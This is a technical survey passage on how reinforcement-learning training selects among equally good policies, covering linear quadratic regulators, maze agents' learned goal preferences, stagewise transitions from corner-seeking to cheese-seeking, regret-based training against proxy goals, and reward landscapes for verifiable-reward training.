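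Fazel, Ge and colleagues showed in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) that this landscape is not convex. Two controllers can each have finite cost while their average makes the system unstable and the cost infinite. Even so, every critical point is a global minimum, so there are no saddles. The gradient is a product of two matrices. The first is zero only at an optimal controller, and the second is the sum of the outer products xxᵀ of the states the system visits. If the starting states cover all directions, the second matrix is invertible, so the gradient can be zero only at an optimum.

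The gap to the lowest cost is also provably at most a constant times the squared length of the gradient. Because the cost goes to infinity as the controller approaches instability, proving that gradient descent converges quickly requires a separate argument. Gradient descent also has to start from a stable controller.

*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) removes the condition on the starting states, drops the penalty on the controls, and assumes that the controller can push the state in any direction. Infinitely many controllers are then optimal. They all give the same controls at the starting states used in training, but can do anything elsewhere.

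Take a system with two coordinates that swaps them at every step, and train it only from the state (1, 0), over two steps. Let a be the factor by which the controlled system multiplies (1, 0) when it moves it to the second coordinate, and b the factor on the way back. Without control, both are 1. The cost is

1 + a² + a²b².

The training loss is lowest when a = 0, for any b. But b determines behavior from the unseen start (0, 1), where b = 0 is best. As long as a is not zero, training from (1, 0) also reaches the second coordinate, so the gradient lowers b. In a system that leaves both coordinates in place, training never reaches the second one, so its factor stays at 1.

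| System and training | Factor from the trained start | Factor from the unseen start |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates stay in place | 0 | 1 |
| Coordinates swap, one gradient step of size ¼ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coordinates swap, gradient flow | 0 | 0.75 |

All three controllers are optimal on the training task. The last two rows differ because a large step removes *a* at once, while small steps shrink it gradually, which weakens the signal about *b*. For the one-step method, Razin and colleagues prove that longer runs help. With 18 steps instead of two, the unseen factor falls to 0.1.

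In the two-feature example, descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights, but policy gradient doesn't do so here. The smallest optimal controller does nothing about the second coordinate and leaves b at 1, but policy gradient acts on that coordinate and changes b. Razin and colleagues warn against carrying over lessons about implicit bias from supervised learning, where the training examples don't depend on the model's behaviour.

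For random systems, they proved that a single gradient step improves behaviour from unseen starts, on average. The guaranteed improvement is tiny, less than one part in ten billion with five dimensions and five steps. Their experiments at that size showed substantial improvement, though usually less than in systems that cycle through all the coordinates.

The researchers also trained neural networks to balance a pendulum and to hover a quadcopter. An untrained controller lets both fall, so they pass through many low positions early in training. The trained controllers handled unseen low starting positions almost perfectly. The researchers also built controllers that performed well from the training starts but failed from these new ones, so performing well on the training task did not by itself guarantee performing well from new starts.

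Later work has mostly kept the assumption that removes this ambiguity. *Policy Learning for Perturbance-wise Linear Quadratic Control Problem* (2025), for instance, requires starting states that cover all directions. In *Multitask LQG Control* (2026), Toso, Fallah and colleagues train one controller for many systems and objectives, and their guarantees weaken as the tasks become more different.

A controller that fails from a starting state it didn't see in training has not learned to control part of the system, which is different from having learned a rival goal. The regulator shows exactly how training can select among equally good policies, but studying goals requires agents that can competently pursue more than one goal.

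### What maze agents prefer

Brown and Young (2026) built such agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent was a convolutional network with 4.8 million weights that took an image of an 8 × 8 maze as input and moved one square at a time. Reaching the goal object gave a reward of 1, and every other move gave a reward of −0.1. The goal was one of 12 objects, which combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

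They trained 12 agents on a single goal and 96 on two goals in sequence, with 3 million steps per stage. They trained another 190 with distractors, which are objects that gave no reward, for a total of 298 agents. In each test, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if any. The test objects included one new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs. They tested each agent on every pair for 100 episodes.

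Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. To check whether they were, Brown and Young scored the objects separately for each agent. As in chess ratings, the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent chooses one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure measures how coherent the preferences are, not how well training history predicts them, because the scores come from the agent's own choices.

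The preferences of the 108 agents trained without distractors showed several patterns:

- **Some features dominate.** Shape usually counted for more than colour, and crosses counted most. The agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but the one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, counted least.
- **Early goals persist.** An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.
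- **Shared features block new ones.** If both goals were red, the second stage strengthened the preference for red, and the agent learned much less about the new shape than it would have without the first stage.
- **Order matters when goals share a feature.** Crosses often counted for much less when they appeared in the second goal instead of the first. When the goals had nothing in common, order had little effect.

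The second row of the two-feature table shows blocking, an effect psychologists know from animal learning. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Some of the training curves also fit this explanation. Most agents did worse for a while when the goal changed, but some did not, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued.

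### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict the preferences from the sequence of training goals alone. In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and the agent is more likely to go to objects with higher values. Training on a goal raises the goal's value to a fixed level, 1/τ. This also raises or lowers other objects' values, depending on how similar they are to the goal. When no distractor is present, each stage moves ten hidden variables along a straight line until the goal's value reaches 1/τ.

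The two-feature example uses the same calculation, with feature strengths of 1 and 3 and a level of 1. For the mazes, the researchers fitted the similarities between features, τ and a starting value to the data. All 298 agents shared these 57 numbers.

The fitted similarities reproduce the patterns above. The table applies the model's formula to red crosses and red diamonds. For simplicity, the calculation starts from zero instead of the fitted starting value.

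| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

After training on a red cross alone, the cross is worth twice as much as the colour. If a red diamond comes first, the cross ends up with little more than a third of that value, because red already provides much of the required total. If the red diamond comes second, the cross ends up with most of that value.

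Brown and Young tested which parts of the model matter by comparing it with versions that left something out. The table gives the share of pairs where each version predicted the preferred object. The last column excludes the outcome where the agent reached neither object, so it better measures preferences between objects.

| Version | All three outcomes | Only the two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.7% | 79.0% |
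| All stages treated as simultaneous | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Last stage only | 77.3% | 71.7% |

The model's values also accounted for about 68% of the variation in the scores. Its error was only about 1% higher on training histories left out of the fit. When it was fitted only to single-stage agents, it still predicted two-stage agents far better than a uniform guess did.

Earlier stages clearly matter, since the version that ignores them does much worse. The evidence that their order matters is weaker. The version that ignores order does only half a percentage point worse, so knowing which goals an agent trained on was nearly as useful here as also knowing their order. One reason may be that order should matter mainly when the goals share exactly one feature, which was true of only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors. Brown and Young suggest that their model may also not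 fully capture the order effects.

The study used one network design, one training algorithm and at most two stages, and each agent had a single random seed. The preference for shapes probably comes from convolutional networks, since earlier studies of image classifiers found it too. A different architecture would need new similarities, and nobody has tested whether the same formula would fit.

### From the corner to the cheese

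Goals can also change within a single stage. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent in a grid where the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and placed at random in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Then it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the third phase.

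They explain the sequence with the Bayesian trade-off between loss and volume from the section on matrix completion. In place of the loss they use regret, the gap between the agent's average return and the best possible one. They prove that after n episodes an idealized Bayesian learner favours policies for which

n × regret + λ log n

is small, where λ is again the learning coefficient. The learner therefore starts with simple policies, those with a small λ, and switches to more complex ones as n grows. In the experiment, regret fell sharply at each transition while the estimated λ rose.

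Suppose a cheese-seeking policy has a λ 10 higher than a corner-seeking policy. If the corner-seeking policy has a regret of 0.1, the learner switches to seeking cheese after about 650 episodes. If the cheese is so rarely outside the corner that this regret is only 0.001, it switches after about 117,000 episodes. If the cheese is always in the corner, both policies have zero regret, and the learner keeps the simpler corner-seeking policy however long it trains.

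The theorem covers the Bayesian learner. Ordinary training behaved similarly in the one small environment tested, but that doesn't establish that volume is the cause. Stages also appear in the linear results, where the different growth rates of the components explain them without reference to volume.

### Training on the worst cases

Abdel Sadek and colleagues change the objective so that misgeneralizing policies are no longer nearly optimal, rather than predicting which of several optimal policies training will find.

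They first prove that a policy can pursue a proxy instead of the intended goal and still be close to optimal in ordinary training, even if some mazes distinguish the two goals. They don't prove that training finds such a policy. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals require different behavior in 1% of training mazes. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, which may be too little to notice. If the goals require different behavior in 90% of mazes after deployment, and pursuing the proxy in those mazes can lower the return by more than 0.5, such a policy can lose more than 0.45 on average.

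The alternative is to minimize worst-case regret, with an adversary choosing the mazes. The agent can see which maze it is in, so some policy is optimal in every maze, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of this minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 in every maze, including those where the goals conflict. In the two-feature example, the adversary would keep presenting conflicts until the system followed the right feature, however rare conflicts were in the original data.

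In practice, the adversary is an algorithm that estimates the agent's regret in many mazes and replays the mazes where regret is highest. A more advanced version also makes small edits to these mazes. The researchers compared both versions with ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes in three environments. The proxy was the corner in the first environment and a dish that usually held the cheese in the second. In the third, the agent had to collect keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in most training mazes but plentiful in the tests, so an agent that had learned to value keys for their own sake would waste time collecting them.

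Ordinary training misgeneralized in the corner and key environments until about 10% of the training mazes separated the goals, and in the dish environment until about 1% did. All the regret-based methods generalized well in the corner environment at 1%. The best combination used edits and a computed value for the highest possible return in each maze. It generalized well at every nonzero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

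That computed value is rarely available outside a toy problem. Without it, the algorithm has to estimate the best possible return from the highest return the agent has achieved so far. In the key environment, agents seldom did well in the separating mazes by chance, so the estimates were too low and the adversary chose the wrong mazes. With these estimates, the version with edits did worse than ordinary training.

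Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that training can include separating mazes and that the reward is correct in them. If no training maze separates the goals, replaying mazes can't help, but editing them can if the edits can create separating mazes, as the researchers confirmed in a further experiment.

### Where the analogy breaks

A supervised loss compares the model with fixed data, but an agent's behaviour determines what data it sees next. The expected reward is still a fixed function of the policy's weights, so in principle it has a list of critical points. But some of the quantities that algorithms use during training have no fixed landscape. Many agents train with a critic, a second network that estimates future rewards or costs, and the critic's loss changes as the policy changes. *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning Control*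 (2026) plots this loss for a cart balancing a pole. The basin is shallower and slightly broader halfway through training than at the end. The paper concludes that gradients useful early on can point the wrong way for the final basin.

Rewards also saturate. Squared error stops the two-feature system on the line w₁ + 3w₂ = 1, but an agent rewarded with probability σ(w₁ + 3w₂), where σ is the logistic function, can always gain a little by increasing its weights. Training never quite ends, so an early goal doesn't persist forever. If earlier training on the small feature left the weights at (1, 0), gradient flow on both features reverses the preference after about 1 unit of time. If it left them at (5, 0), the reversal takes about 7,700 units, because the success probability is already above 99% and the gradient is tiny. How long an early goal lasts can therefore depend on how thoroughly the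 agent learned it. Brown and Young's model avoids this by adding a bonus for randomness, which gives each stage a definite endpoint.

Goals need not be sums of features either. An agent might pursue red objects only when no wall is near, or pursue the nearest object of any kind. Brown and Young tested a version with interactions between pairs of features. It predicted slightly worse than the full model, but their objects were already combinations of a colour and a shape.

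The most relevant landscape analysis for language models so far examines whether training finds a solution and does not address goals. *RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign* (Rubin and Ringel, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer. This is the main method behind recent gains in language models' reasoning. In the paper's toy task, the model reads a sequence of symbols, writes one symbol at each step, and earns a reward only if the last symbol it writes is the correct product of the whole sequence.

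The analysis replaces the network with a table that gives the probability of each output symbol in each local context. If the table has separate entries for every position in the sequence, the expected reward is linear in each entry's probabilities when the others stay fixed. For simple models of this kind with uncorrelated inputs, every local maximum of the reward is provably global. If different positions share entries and the inputs are correlated, suboptimal local maxima appear. Networks such as transformers reuse their weights across positions, so the case without suboptimal maxima is less realistic.

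Even without bad maxima, training the tables often failed because it stalled on flat regions where many policies earn the same reward. Random search over deterministic tables solved the same tasks. Adding a strong bonus for randomness to training removed most of the difference between the two methods. With this bonus and a gradual increase in difficulty, a transformer trained from scratch often learned the task perfectly.

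This task has many optimal policies. Suppose the model has to report whether a sequence of five 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It can keep a running answer at each step, but it can also swap the meanings of 0 and 1 at any of the four intermediate steps, as long as later steps read them correctly. That gives 16 policies with different intermediate outputs, all of which earn perfect reward, just as going to the corner and going to the cheese earned the same reward.

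Companies train language models in several stages with different data and rewards, and some of these stages aim to shape the model's values. The maze results suggest that early stages can influence the model's final preferences, but Brown and Young did not test language models and present their work as a foundation for studying them. Simon and colleagues expect a theory that fits realistic networks to break down in many small, handcrafted cases. The solvable problems and mazes here are small and handcrafted, so their formulas may not carry over to realistic networks either.
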